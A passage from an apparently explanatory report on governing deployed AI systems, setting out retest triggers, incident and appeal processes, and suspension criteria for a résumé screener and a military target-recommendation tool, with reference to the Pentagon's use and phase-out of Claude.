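Some changes should trigger a new test automatically:

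| Change | Résumé screener | Target-recommendation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model or instructions | The vendor replaces the model, or the employer edits the prompt | A new supplier's model, or a new version of the detector |
| Data | A new application form or file format | A new sensor, satellite feed or database |
| Cases | Applicants for a different job | A new region, or new enemy camouflage |
| Time | A year since the last full test | A fixed period since staff last compared records with recent evidence |

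The buyer can apply the first trigger only if it knows about the change. Deployed versions of Claude stayed the same until the Pentagon replaced them, so a new version was easy to notice. A vendor that runs its screener on its own servers can change the model at any time. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice and let the employer keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

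#### Incidents and appeals

Staff should report near misses as well as harm. If an analyst notices that a proposed target is now a clinic and removes it from the list, nobody is hurt, but the same fault may affect other records. The report should go to everyone who uses the same software or data, and the case should be added to the tests that the next version has to pass. Staff will report less if managers punish them for slowing the work.

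People outside the organisation can find errors that staff miss. A rejected applicant should be able to see the facts the software extracted, correct them, and get a decision from someone with the authority to reverse the rejection. Suppose 40 applicants appeal and the employer reverses 10 rejections, 8 of them because the software failed to extract a licence from the application. The employer should then check all its other rejections for the same fault, since most people with a valid complaint will never appeal.

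Civilians cannot appeal against a strike before it happens. The closest equivalent is a way for aid groups and local authorities to report the locations of schools and clinics in advance, provided the reports reach the database that planners use. After a strike, survivors need a way to submit evidence to investigators who can examine the software's logs. Without those logs, people investigating a claim like Barakat's cannot tell what part the software played.

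#### Withdrawal criteria

Before an organisation starts using a system, it should set the conditions for suspending it. Once staff depend on the system, they have a strong motive to explain away a bad result.

The employer can set a numerical limit for a screener. Suppose the employer submits 100 new test applications from capable drivers each month, and the screener normally rejects 3 per cent of them. The employer wants to know quickly if that rate rises to 10 per cent.

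| Rule | Needless suspensions at the normal 3% | Chance of detecting a rise to 10% in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend after 6 or more rejections | About one a year | 94% |
| Suspend after 8 or more rejections | About one in eight years | 79% |

The stricter rule is probably better if recruiters can easily take over for a week. If they can't, the employer might choose the looser rule and test more often.

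A monthly count is too slow for a targeting tool. After even one confirmed case of the tool recommending a school as a target, whether or not a strike followed, the armed force should suspend recommendations of that type until investigators find the cause. Resuming them should require new approval from someone outside the unit that uses the tool.

Suspending a system is realistic only if people can do the work another way. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. US Central Command reportedly used the model in strikes on Iran within hours of the order. Olson (2026) writes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. The order was made for political rather than technical reasons, but commanders would have faced the same problem if the model had a dangerous fault. The appeals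 court's worry about models that stop during an operation also applies to a sudden withdrawal.

Before approving a system, an organisation should have staff work without it for a few days and measure how many decisions they can make safely. If a targeting cell can properly check 50 sites a day without the software, commanders need a plan for operating at that rate.
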